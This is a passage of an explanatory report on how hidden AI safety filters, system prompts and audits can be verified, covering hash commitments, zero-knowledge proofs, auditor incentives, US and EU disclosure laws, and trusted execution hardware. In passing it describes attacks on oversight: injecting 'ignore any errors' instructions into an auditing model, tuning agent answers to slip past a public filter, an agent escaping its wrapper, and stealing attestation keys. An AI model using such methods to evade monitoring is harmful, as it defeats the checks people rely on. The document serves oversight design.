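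Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and confirmed in December 2022 that it had dropped it. Its web page *Expanded Protections for Children* now describes only a feature that warns children about nude images and doesn't report anything to Apple. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who writes Cryptography Engineering, later counted the plan among Apple's big mistakes because it would have made it easier for governments to enforce other kinds of scanning. No auditor ever checked a live list, so nobody knows how well the audits would have worked. But the promise of an audit did not persuade people who objected to having any such scanner on their phones.

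### Proofs that the public can check

Educated Guesswork called Apple's plan to prove the table's correctness on its campus surprising, because a zero-knowledge proof might have convinced everyone. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) develops cryptographic checks of this sort for systems like Apple's. It groups criticisms of these systems into doubts about the list and doubts about the software that uses it, and says that technology alone cannot fully resolve either. Its protocols provide three kinds of evidence.

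The operator can prove to the public that particular outside organisations have approved the list. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the list or trusting the operator. The proof is stronger than a promise that two organisations contributed, but organisations that collude can still approve a bad list.

**Absence of particular lawful content.** The operator can prove that a given picture, such as a famous photo of a protest, is not on the list. In a toy example, all numbers are remainders after division by 23, as with Pedersen's commitments. Suppose the operator blinds fingerprints by raising them to a secret power, 3, and has published 4^3, which is 18. The photo's fingerprint is 9. If the photo were on the list, its position in the table would contain 9^3, which is 16, but that position contains 13. The operator publishes the 16 with a zero-knowledge proof that the same secret power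 turns 4 into 18 and 9 into 16. Everyone can then see that the entry is for something else.

Such a proof covers only the pictures that people think to ask about. A government that wanted to find members of an obscure group could use a picture nobody else had heard of.

**Delayed notice of false matches.** The system eventually tells users if one of their images matched by mistake. Delayed notice would also help with AI filters. A notice that arrived a month later would be little use to an attacker testing thousands of wordings, but it would still let a researcher discover that a filter had spoiled her results.

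Scheffler and colleagues call their protocols "practical, efficient, and compatible with existing PHM [private hash matching] constructions". Their code, in CITP's *public-verification* (2021), includes a benchmark, so other people can measure the protocols' performance on their own machines. Performance on Apple's list would be a poor guide to performance on an AI filter, because the filter requires far more computation. Proving that one table entry differs from another takes a few operations on large numbers, whereas a proof about a classifier's score has to cover billions of multiplications.

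*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) mentions other uses for hidden lists, such as blocking spam callers, phishing sites and malware. These lists also have to work when a service can't read its users' messages. An AI provider that blocks certain names or web addresses could use the same kind of proof for that part of its filter.

### An auditor the provider chooses and pays

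An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to please its client. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. In their two-year experiment, published in 2013, some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

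AI providers could pay into a similar fund, and a body they don't control could assign the auditors. Commitments make the repeat checks easier, because a second auditor can open the same root a year later and run the same tests on an identical filter, whereas a factory's smoke is gone by the time another inspector arrives. An auditor who knows this may happen has less to gain from a flattering report. There may be few qualified auditors, though, and many will have worked for the companies they examine or hope to.

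Government testers, such as those who tested Anthropic's classifiers, don't depend on the provider for their income. But a government may want a filter to block more, or may want to keep quiet about a weakness its intelligence services could use. Apple's critics would not have accepted a government agency as the only auditor. A finding signed by both a public body and a civil society group would be harder to dismiss.

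### A narrow audit with a broad headline

Apple's auditor could have accurately reported that the table contained only fingerprints submitted by two organisations, and many people would have taken this to mean that all of them came from abuse images. An AI provider could create the same confusion by having an auditor test its filter only in English and then announcing that independent experts had approved its safeguards.

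The auditor can reduce this risk by stating, in the same signed text as the result, the exact claim it tested and which components it did not open. The contract can forbid the provider to quote the result without linking to that text. Letting the auditor rather than the provider decide what to test also helps. The time the provider pays for still limits the testing, so the auditor should report how long it had and which tests it would have run with more time.

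If an auditor on the provider's premises uses the provider's computer to recompute the root, that computer could display the expected answer without doing the computation. The auditor should therefore bring its own machine and software. To protect its secrets, the provider can insist on erasing the machine before it leaves the building.

### Leaks through the auditor

Every auditor with a copy of the filter is another target for thieves. If each of five auditors has a 2% chance per year of losing its copy, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is almost 10% a year. If the auditors instead hold shares of the key to an encrypted copy, and any two shares can open it, a thief has to steal two shares, and the chance of a leak falls to about 0.4%. Splitting the key protects only the stored file, because an auditor has to see the filter to test it.

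A provider can therefore let auditors examine its filter only in a secure room, as Apple planned to do, and record what they open. Giving each reader a slightly different copy, a common way to trace leaks, doesn't work with a commitment because a marked copy would fail the auditor's check. The provider could commit to every marked copy as a separate component, but it would then have to prove that the copies differ only in their marks.

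The finding can also help attackers. Learning that "the filter missed most requests disguised as poetry" would save them weeks of experiments. The auditor can publish the number of misses, send the examples to the provider privately, and release them after an agreed time for repairs. The deadline should apply even if the provider hasn't fixed the problem. Otherwise, the provider could keep an embarrassing result secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

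Some providers might prefer to use a program running on an isolated machine as the auditor, because it can't leak. Such a program can run fixed tests and report only the score, but it won't detect a suspicious line of code that it wasn't written to look for.

### Components outside the commitment

Apple's root covered the table on the phone but not the second perceptual hash on its servers or the instructions to its reviewers. Educated Guesswork noted that the second hash had to stay secret and that Apple could replace it without changing anything on users' phones. Apple could also have put a secret country-specific filter on its servers, and an auditor could have opened the table every month without finding it.

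To look for such extra parts, an auditor can run a set of requests through the opened filter, send the same requests to the service through ordinary customer accounts, and investigate any that get a different result. If an undeclared component changes the outcome of 1% of such requests, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. The provider must not be able to recognise the accounts, so the auditor should have other people open them.

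This test can miss some extra filters and instructions. An auditor whose accounts are all in other countries will miss a filter that affects only customers in one country, and probably no one will notice a filter that affects a single journalist. An extra instruction may also make answers slightly worse without blocking anything, which is hard to tell apart from the model's normal variation. The auditor can also interview engineers and inspect the software that connects the components. Employees who know about an undeclared filter need a safe way to report it.

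### Changes after the audit

An auditor's finding about one root does not apply to the next root the provider publishes. Apple planned to change its table only with a new version of the operating system, which would have given auditors time to keep up. AI filters change more often. If a provider updates its filter every ten days, it will publish about 36 roots a year, and auditing each one in full would be very expensive.

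The auditor can save work by examining only what has changed. If the provider reuses the old salts for unchanged components, the hashes will show, for example, that only the filter's weights are new. The auditor could then rerun its standard tests in an afternoon without re-examining the system prompt.

Auditors could also check past versions at random. Suppose the provider used a lax filter in four of the 36 periods, perhaps to save computing power when demand was high. An auditor who opened six versions at the end of the year would have a 53% chance of finding at least one of the four, and opening twelve would raise the chance to 82%. The provider can't avoid this by altering its records in December, because it published the roots when it made the changes.

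Some changes are too urgent to wait for an audit. When someone publishes a jailbreak on a Friday night, users are safer if the provider installs a new filter immediately. The provider should mark the new root as unaudited, and the auditor can examine that version the following week.

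## What the law lets providers withhold, and from whom

An audit that a provider arranges for itself covers only what the provider agrees to. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have begun to decide what the largest developers must publish, what they may redact and who can read the rest.

| Law | Start date in the law | What the public sees | Who outside the company gets the full text |
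|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | a summary, in some cases | the EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | documents with redactions | nobody automatically |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | documents with redactions | nobody automatically |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | documents and an audit report, with redactions | the auditor |

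Given these dates, only the EU and California laws bind developers in December 2026. The state laws may not last in their present form, because the Trump administration wants a single federal law to replace them.

### Publish, redact and explain

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its requirements are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With every new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in a system card.

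The developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the redacted text for five years. Readers of Anthropic's report on its 2025 safeguards, which predates the law, can't tell which reason applies to which redaction. They would learn much more from a label beside each one, such as "filter thresholds removed, cybersecurity".

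SB 53 doesn't require developers to give the state the unredacted text. California's Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports of serious incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and both are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general would probably need a subpoena or a lawsuit to see a redacted paragraph.

Legislators have twice tried to give officials more access. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol, according to the bill summary on LegiPlex. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 gave two state bodies the unredacted protocol and required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).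 The governor had already negotiated a replacement with lawmakers, and she signed it in March 2026. The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has neither requirement and copies California's redaction rule almost word for word.

New York may still eventually require more than California does. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that a new state office can issue regulations, possibly including "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office might therefore be able to demand more evidence about redacted text without a new statute.

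### Europe gives the regulator the fuller version

Under the EU's AI Act (2024), the provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation and, if asked, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Office can also demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Officials must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. A provider that gives them misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

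The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. For the most capable models, signatories give the AI Office an unredacted safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish only summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards if published.

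European law may therefore give the public less to read than California law does, but it gives the regulator far more. The European arrangement suits secrets that would help attackers, provided the AI Office has enough experts to understand the documents it receives and can keep them from leaking.

### Illinois gives it to an auditor

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents.

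The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year if it dislikes the report. The factories in Gujarat also chose and paid their auditors, who underreported pollution.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with "appropriate redactions". State officials also receive the redacted version, even if they ask for access. Under this procedure, a private auditor can therefore read passages that the Illinois attorney general can't. The law exempts any unredacted copy in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected that the state might sometimes obtain the full report.

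The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's publication rules and with its own framework. If the developer promises in its framework only to "maintain appropriate filters", a weak filter could pass the audit. But the law also prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the audit covers compliance with that ban. An auditor who finds a false public claim about a filter therefore has good reason to report it.

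Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a wider shift from disclosure to verification. California has moved in that direction more cautiously. CIO Dive reported that on September 9, 2026, the state's governor signed SB 813, which sets up a system for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. Neither law seems to require developers to undergo audits. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework. The software industry group BSA welcomed late amendments stating that developers don't have to hire a verifier, but still thought the bill was premature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis said the 2025 version of AB 1405 neither required audits nor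 prescribed how to conduct them.

A register of auditors could still help a provider that wants an audit to find someone who has accepted duties of confidentiality, and the public can check whether that auditor has registered. LegiList's digest of AB 1405, written before the bill passed, listed restrictions on disclosing confidential information among the rules for auditors. But a provider with something to hide can decline to hire an auditor.

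The industry's own promises from September 2026 have even less legal force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer and examine its models. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. On September 29, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. The Associated Press called it an accord to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An embedded evaluator might learn more about a filter than an Illinois auditor, who visits once a year, but the company decides what the evaluator may see and publish.

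### How far these laws reach filters, thresholds and prompts

The publication rules in California, New York and Illinois never mention safety filters or system prompts. The "thresholds" in them are levels of dangerous ability in a model, such as being able to help a novice build a weapon, not the score at which a filter acts.

These laws cover a filter only as a "mitigation" of catastrophic risk. All three define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A filter against biological weapons qualifies, but the system prompt that Anthropic changed to improve conversations about suicide and the instructions behind Grok's political outbursts probably don't.

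The laws also barely cover changes to a filter. A developer has to publish a new report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model, but it could argue that retraining a separate filter, or doubling the filter's threshold, does not modify the model. The developer's framework has to explain what it counts as a substantial modification, which leaves much of the decision to the developer.

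The European code goes further by requiring a report to the AI Office that describes the safety measures in place. It lists filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of such a measure, but doesn't specifically require the value of a filter's threshold. The report must also include the system prompt, so the regulator receives at least one version of it. These duties apply only to signatories with models in the highest risk category.

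### Redact and retain, or commit and retain

Suppose a developer publishes its framework in March 2027 with one sentence blacked out. The hidden sentence says that the biology filter blocks any request with a score above 0.80. In 2029 someone uses the service to make a weapon, and the attorney general demands the full document. The developer has kept it, as the law requires, but changes 0.80 to 0.40 before handing it over. The altered copy still matches all the visible text in the published version.

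Investigators might still catch the company through old backups, e-mails or an employee's testimony. Destroying or falsifying evidence can also be a crime, which deters many people. But the published document doesn't help investigators, because any sentence of the right length would fit the gap.

Under "commit and retain", the developer would also print a salted hash of the hidden sentence next to the black bar. When the attorney general later received the sentence and its salt, anyone in the office could recompute the hash in under a second, and the version with 0.40 would not match the printed hash.

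The developer should commit to each redaction separately and keep the salts for as long as it keeps the text. A five-year retention period may be too short for a model that stays in service for six. Illinois has a better rule for audit reports, which a developer must keep while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

A commitment can't force a company to reveal the hidden text, but a law could require the company to hand over the text and its salt. Neither the law nor the hash would make the text true. If the text gave a threshold other than 0.95, but the filter acted at 0.95 in March 2027, the hash would preserve a false statement.

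SB 53 and the publication and redaction rules in New York and Illinois require no such value. Illinois does require developers to provide some summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", but anyone can alter a machine-readable file. The European code comes closest, because its documentation form gives a secure hash as an example of evidence that a model is authentic, if the provider distributes the model's files. For a hosted service, a web address is enough. Signatories also promise to protect their records from "unintended alterations", which doesn't cover deliberate changes by the provider.

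A developer could add hashes voluntarily, and SB 53 encourages disclosures that are "superior to" industry best practices. Legislators could also require hashes at almost no cost to companies.

This protection matters more for the Illinois audit than for the published documents. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove anything, and may restrict note-taking. An auditor who obeys leaves with no record of which filter or document it examined. Printing a 64-character root in the audit report, which must already describe "the nature of the information reviewed", would provide that record without disclosing any secret. The auditor should get permission for this in the contract, because a strict ban on notes would also cover the root.

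### What counts as a trade secret

All these redaction rules protect trade secrets, so it matters which parts of a safeguard qualify. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016), information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. EU law uses a similar test.

A filter's weights and training examples on a locked server fit this definition well, but a threshold by itself fits less well. A system prompt is harder to classify. It may have taken months to write, but if any customer can get it by asking the chatbot, a court may decide that it was easy to find out. In a 2025 lawsuit, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a rival, Pathway Medical, of tricking OpenEvidence's chatbot into revealing its system prompt, which OpenEvidence claimed as a trade secret.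 A company that publishes its system prompt can no longer claim it as a trade secret.

Trade-secret law protects secrets from competitors more than from the state. In the United States, people are immune from liability for revealing a trade secret when they confidentially report a suspected violation of law to a government official. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations of the act, but only if they work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who knew of an undeclared filter for one large customer might not be covered.

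Governments have reasons to be careful with companies' secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that data Monsanto had given a regulator was property. If the regulator disclosed data it had guaranteed to keep confidential, the government could owe the company compensation. Requiring a salted commitment would avoid this problem.

### Proofs in place of disclosure

To prove in court that a rival stole its secret filter, a company may have to show the filter to that rival's lawyers and experts. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) calls this a verification dilemma, in which a party must either reveal too much or fail to prove its point. The paper finds the same dilemma in business deals, identity checks and government oversight of algorithms.

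TargetSmart, a political data firm, alleged in a 2018 complaint that it gave confidential code and client information to a supposed investor that turned out to represent its main competitor. The investor had signed a confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement at best lets the victim claim damages after a leak, and the damages are often hard to prove.

Bamberger and colleagues propose that litigants use zero-knowledge proofs to establish how similar their secrets are without exchanging them. Suppose one AI company accuses another of copying its 50,000 filter training examples. Each company commits to its own set, and a joint proof shows how many examples the sets have in common. An overlap of 41,000 would strongly suggest copying or a common source. If the overlap were three, the accuser would probably drop the case, and neither company would have seen the other's data.

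The proof covers only the data the defendant committed to. A defendant could remove the copied examples and then commit, so a commitment made before the dispute is much better evidence. The defendant could also have reworded every example, and an exact comparison would then find no matches. The court would have to choose a test for near copies, and the two sides would fight over that choice much as they now fight over disclosure.

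Proofs about secret code can miss important problems, as a program used in criminal cases shows. New York City's crime laboratory used the secret Forensic Statistical Tool to estimate whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixed sample. ProPublica reported in 2017 that a judge had let a defence expert read the code, and that the expert found it discarded some data in a way users might not know about. A proof that the laboratory had run the approved program would not have revealed this, because nobody had thought to ask about it. Someone may also have to read a safety filter's code to learn what to ask.

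### When a claim about a hidden safeguard is deceptive

Consumer law covers many statements that the AI safety laws don't reach. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive. It also expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them.

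The FTC has applied these rules to security features that users couldn't inspect. In 2020 it accused the video service Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption, which should prevent even the company from reading users' communications, while keeping keys that could have let it access meetings. In 2024 it accused Evolv, which makes AI-based security scanners, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. Both companies settled. A chatbot provider that misstated what its filter catches, or how rarely it blocks harmless questions, would be open to similar accusations.

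How strong a case would be depends on the wording. These claims and facts are invented:

| Public claim | Hidden fact | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "We care deeply about safety" | the filter is poor | weak case, too vague to test |
| "Our filter checks every request" | the largest client is exempt | strong case if users rely on the claim |
| "Our filter blocks 98% of weapons requests" | true in March, but the provider raised the threshold in April | strong case if the claim stays up |
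| "Independent experts tested our safeguards" | they tested one filter, in English | depends on what users take it to mean |

A provider can also mislead customers by leaving something out. In its launch post for Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify users of some interventions, while it disclosed the invisible safeguard in the system card. A regulator would have had to ask whether a reasonable customer who read the post would expect to hear about every intervention, and whether a passage in a long technical document corrected that impression. The FTC has long held that fine print doesn't cure a misleading headline. In Anthropic's favour, it did disclose the safeguard and expected it to affect very little traffic. A provider that hid such a safeguard while promising full answers would have a much weaker defence.

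The state AI laws have a narrower ban. California, New York and Illinois prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that didn't know about a bug like the one Sharma and colleagues found, which let flagged text through, might therefore avoid a penalty under SB 53 and still face the FTC. The maximum penalties are small for companies with revenues in the billions. California's is $1 million per violation. New York's rises to $3 million after the first violation, as does Illinois's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

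Voluntary pledges can acquire some legal force in this way. No one can sue a company just for ignoring the White House accord, but if it tells customers that an external auditor reviews its safeguards and no auditor does, the FTC can treat that as deception. The same applies if a provider publishes a root, says it represents the filter protecting its users, and runs a different filter. The root and the description would prove what the provider claimed. To win, the FTC would also need evidence of what the servers were running at the time, and the provider may hold the only logs.

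## Showing that a hidden filter ran, with secure hardware

When a regulator asks which filter a provider was running on a certain day, the provider can answer from its logs, but it could have edited them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can produce stronger evidence when the service responds to a request. A TEE is an isolated part of a processor or cloud machine, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read its memory or change the program running in it. It can also sign an attestation of the code it loaded and the data that code handled.

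### How attestation works

Suppose a provider wants to prove that its filter checked a particular answer.

1. The provider publishes the source code of a program that contains the filter, and loads the program into a TEE.
2. Before the program starts, the TEE computes its hash, known as the measurement.
3. The program takes a user's request, gets an answer from the model and runs the filter on both.
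4. The program hashes the request and the answer together and passes the result to the TEE.
5. The TEE signs the measurement and this hash with a key that should never leave the hardware. The user receives the signed document along with the answer.

The user's software can then check the document without contacting the provider.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature traces back to the hardware maker or cloud company | the provider wrote the attestation itself |
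| The measurement equals the hash of the published program | the provider ran a different program |
| The other hash matches the request sent and the answer received | someone changed either one on the way |

If the published code released this answer, and never releases one without running the filter, then the filter ran. Someone therefore has to read the code and look for ways around the filter, such as the bug that let flagged text through in the test by Sharma and colleagues. Few users will do this, or compile the code to find out what the measurement should be, so most would rely on security researchers.

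The user's software should also send a fresh random value for the program to include in the hash. Otherwise the provider could stop running the program and answer common questions by replaying recorded answers with their old attestations.

### A public filter around a private agent

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a March 2026 paper from the company Sahara AI and the University of Southern California, applies this method to AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks such as searching the web or replying to messages. A public "wrapper" program contains the filter and controls everything that enters or leaves the private agent. The developer loads the agent, including its system prompt, only after the TEE has measured the wrapper, so users can verify the filter without learning anything about the agent.

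The researchers tried this in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, with an open-source agent called OpenClaw that used GPT-5.1 as its model. They changed the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. The checks caught every change. This is good evidence that the checks work as designed, but the researchers did not try to break into the TEE or exploit a bug in the wrapper.

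Running inside the TEE made everything 25% to 38% slower.

| Task | Ordinary machine | In the TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's answers in the content test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact checker | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's answers in the fact test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Each attestation added about 100 milliseconds, and checking one took about 5 milliseconds. The price of the machine rose from $0.0104 to $0.192 an hour, or 18.5 times as much, because the TEE has to keep the whole system in memory and so needs a larger machine than the agent would otherwise use. The increase would be proportionally smaller for a provider that already uses large machines.

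In the test, the content filter, Meta's Llama Guard 3, missed 46% of unsafe items, and 41% of the items it flagged were harmless. Every answer it wrongly let through could still reach the user with a valid attestation. A dishonest developer can also download the public filter and practise against it until the agent's misleading answers pass. The researchers therefore warn against interpreting or advertising their proof as proof of safety.

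They also point out that the agent runs inside the same TEE as the filter. If the wrapper has a flaw that lets the agent run commands there, the agent could bypass the filter. Allowing the developer to load only text, such as prompts, would reduce this risk.

Their chat demonstration has a different weakness, because its attestation covers the answer but not the question. Someone could take an attested answer such as "Yes, that dose is safe" and show it under a question about another drug.

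### A secret filter in a public wrapper

A provider could reverse this design by putting a secret filter in a public wrapper. The researchers did not build or test this version, so what follows is reasoning from their design. Suppose the provider has published a root for its hidden components, and an auditor has examined the filter and signed a finding that includes the root.

1. The TEE loads and measures the public wrapper, which contains the code that acts on the filter's scores but not the filter itself.
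2. The provider sends the filter's weights, the threshold and their salts to the wrapper over an encrypted connection.
3. The wrapper computes the root from them. In the tree of eight components described earlier, it would also need two hashes from the provider, P₁₂ and Q₅₆₇₈.
4. The wrapper runs the filter on each request and answer, and includes the root in what the TEE signs.
5. The user's software compares the root with the one in the auditor's finding.

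In the invented audit described earlier, the root began 7c41e09a. If an answer's attestation contained the same root, the user's software could report that the answer had passed through the filter that blocked 1,964 of the auditor's 2,000 harmful requests.

The user would then have evidence that the audited filter checked this particular answer, which neither the commitment nor the audit provides alone. If the provider secretly raised the threshold, the root would change and the user's software would detect it. Outside attackers still couldn't get a copy of the filter to test attacks on. If a separate company made the filter, it could send the encrypted weights directly to the TEE, and then even the agent's developer would have no copy to test attacks on.

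A public wrapper would also make it harder to hide safeguards from users. If the wrapper weakened flagged answers without telling the user, as Anthropic first planned for Claude Fable 5, anyone could see that in its code. The provider could still put such a safeguard in the model, outside the wrapper.

However, users could no longer judge the filter themselves, as they can with Llama Guard. The attestation would still be valid even if the filter blocked nothing, so users would depend entirely on the auditor to know whether the filter was any good. They would also often see roots that no auditor had examined yet.

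Secret code is riskier to load than secret weights because it could change the root that the wrapper reports or send the answer out before the filter has finished. If the provider keeps some code secret, the auditor should read it, and the wrapper should run it in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can't interfere with the rest of the program.

### Running the audit inside the TEE

The auditor in this arrangement still sees the filter and could leak it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by running the tests in a TEE too. Its method is designed for a secret model, but it could also work for a secret filter.

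The provider sends the encrypted model to the TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and the code that grades the answers. Neither can read what the other sent. The TEE runs the tests and signs a single overall score together with hashes of the model, the questions and the code. This record goes into a public log.

When the provider later offers the model to users, it loads the model into a TEE again. The TEE hashes the model and stops if the result doesn't match the audited model's hash. With each answer, the user gets an attestation that links the model, the request, the answer and the audit score. A user who receives a harmful answer could give the attestation to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

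The provider never sees the questions, so it can't train its model to pass them, and the auditor could reuse them on each new version. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider could train its model this way when the test data is public.

The prototype was slow and expensive because Nitro Enclaves had no graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a fairly small model, at 1.84 tokens a second. At that speed, a 400-token answer would take over three and a half minutes, compared with two seconds on a GPU.

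| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, in the TEE | $5.80 |
| Ordinary processor, no TEE | $2.61 |
| GPU, no TEE | $0.12 |

The TEE roughly doubled the cost and the lack of a GPU multiplied it by about 22, so the prototype was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues give 21.7 times as the overall figure, but their own prices support this only for the machine without a TEE. They thought GPUs with TEE support could bring the overhead down to about five times the normal cost.

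Newer hardware has made such systems more practical. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a test environment for regulators that uses an Intel TEE and an Nvidia H100 GPU. Before an agent acts, for example by sending an e-mail, a program in the TEE checks the action against a list of what the user's task requires and against the relevant regulations, and blocks it if it doesn't fit. The TEE signs a record of every action and decision, which several regulators can check without trusting one another. Producing this evidence added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the slowdown from running the model in a TEE.

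### An auditor in a box

A language model can often answer questions that a fixed test can't, such as whether a secret prompt contains an instruction to favour one political party. *Auditor in a box* (2026) proposes running a language model inside a TEE, letting it read the secret material, and releasing only its verdict.

The two sides first agree on a plan that specifies the inputs, the code, the questions for the model and the allowed output. Both sign it and send their encrypted data to the TEE. An ordinary program checks the output and can limit it to a single yes or no, whatever the model writes.

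One proposed use is checking filters that scan users' conversations. The same classifier can look for weapons recipes or for political opinions, depending on a written description that users never see. In an example plan, the model in the secure hardware compares this hidden description with the company's published monitoring policy, and the company can run the classifier only if the description passes. Users then have evidence that the hidden filter stays within the policy, although they have to trust the model's comparison.

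A reader of the post objected that either party could easily tamper with the data it submits. Commitments would help because the box could compute the root of the submitted filter and continue only if it matched the published root.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) presents a similar system and measures how well it worked. The model can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. A limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits per session, which is far too little to reconstruct a filter's weights.

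This cap wouldn't protect a threshold that has only 101 possible values. Someone could ask "Is it above 0.50?", then "Is it above 0.25?", and find it in seven questions. A plan for auditing a filter should therefore limit which questions are allowed, as well as how many.

Rowstron tested the system on the code of 21 published computer science papers, treating the code as secret. When given the wrong paper, the system correctly reported every time that the code did not implement it. It was less consistent on three broader questions, such as whether the code looked complete and tested. Changing only the paper changed 18 of those 63 answers. An audit question such as whether a filter is "well designed" might get similarly unstable answers.

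The company under audit can also hide instructions to the auditing model, such as "ignore any errors", in its own files. Rowstron concedes that the system can't reliably prevent this. But the company has to submit hashes of all its files before the questions begin, and the log records which files the model read, so a successful trick leaves signed evidence. This evidence would deter a company only if it thought someone might later force it to hand over the files.

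The experiment used a simulated TEE and sent the code to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview over the internet, because small models that fit in an ordinary TEE did worse. Google could therefore see code that was meant to be secret, which would be unacceptable to many of its competitors. Running a strong model on a GPU with TEE support would remove the need to send the code to Google.

### Broken hardware and the owner of the machine

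All of these systems fail if someone extracts the TEE's signing key. A provider with the key could sign an attestation for a filter that never ran, and users' checks would all succeed.

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed such an attack, called TEE.fail. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and uses the captured data to recover keys from Intel and AMD systems, according to SecurityWeek. The stolen attestation keys can also undermine Nvidia's protections for GPUs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that a related attack on an older Intel system, announced a month earlier, took under $1,000 of hardware and under 45 minutes.

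Both attacks require access to the machine. That is reassuring for a company that uses a TEE to keep out strangers, but much less so when the evidence is meant to constrain the machine's owner, because a provider with its own data centre could attach the device. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider, so their system would be weakest in this case.

Renting machines from a separate cloud company is safer, since the AI provider's staff normally have no physical access to them, but it doesn't protect against software attacks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server processors.

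Users then have to trust the cloud company. "Proof-of-Guardrail" relies on Amazon to measure the code correctly and guard the key, and argues that a developer who already uses Amazon's cloud needs no additional auditor. But users who rely on the attestation may never have chosen Amazon. An AI developer that used its own cloud would be vouching for itself.

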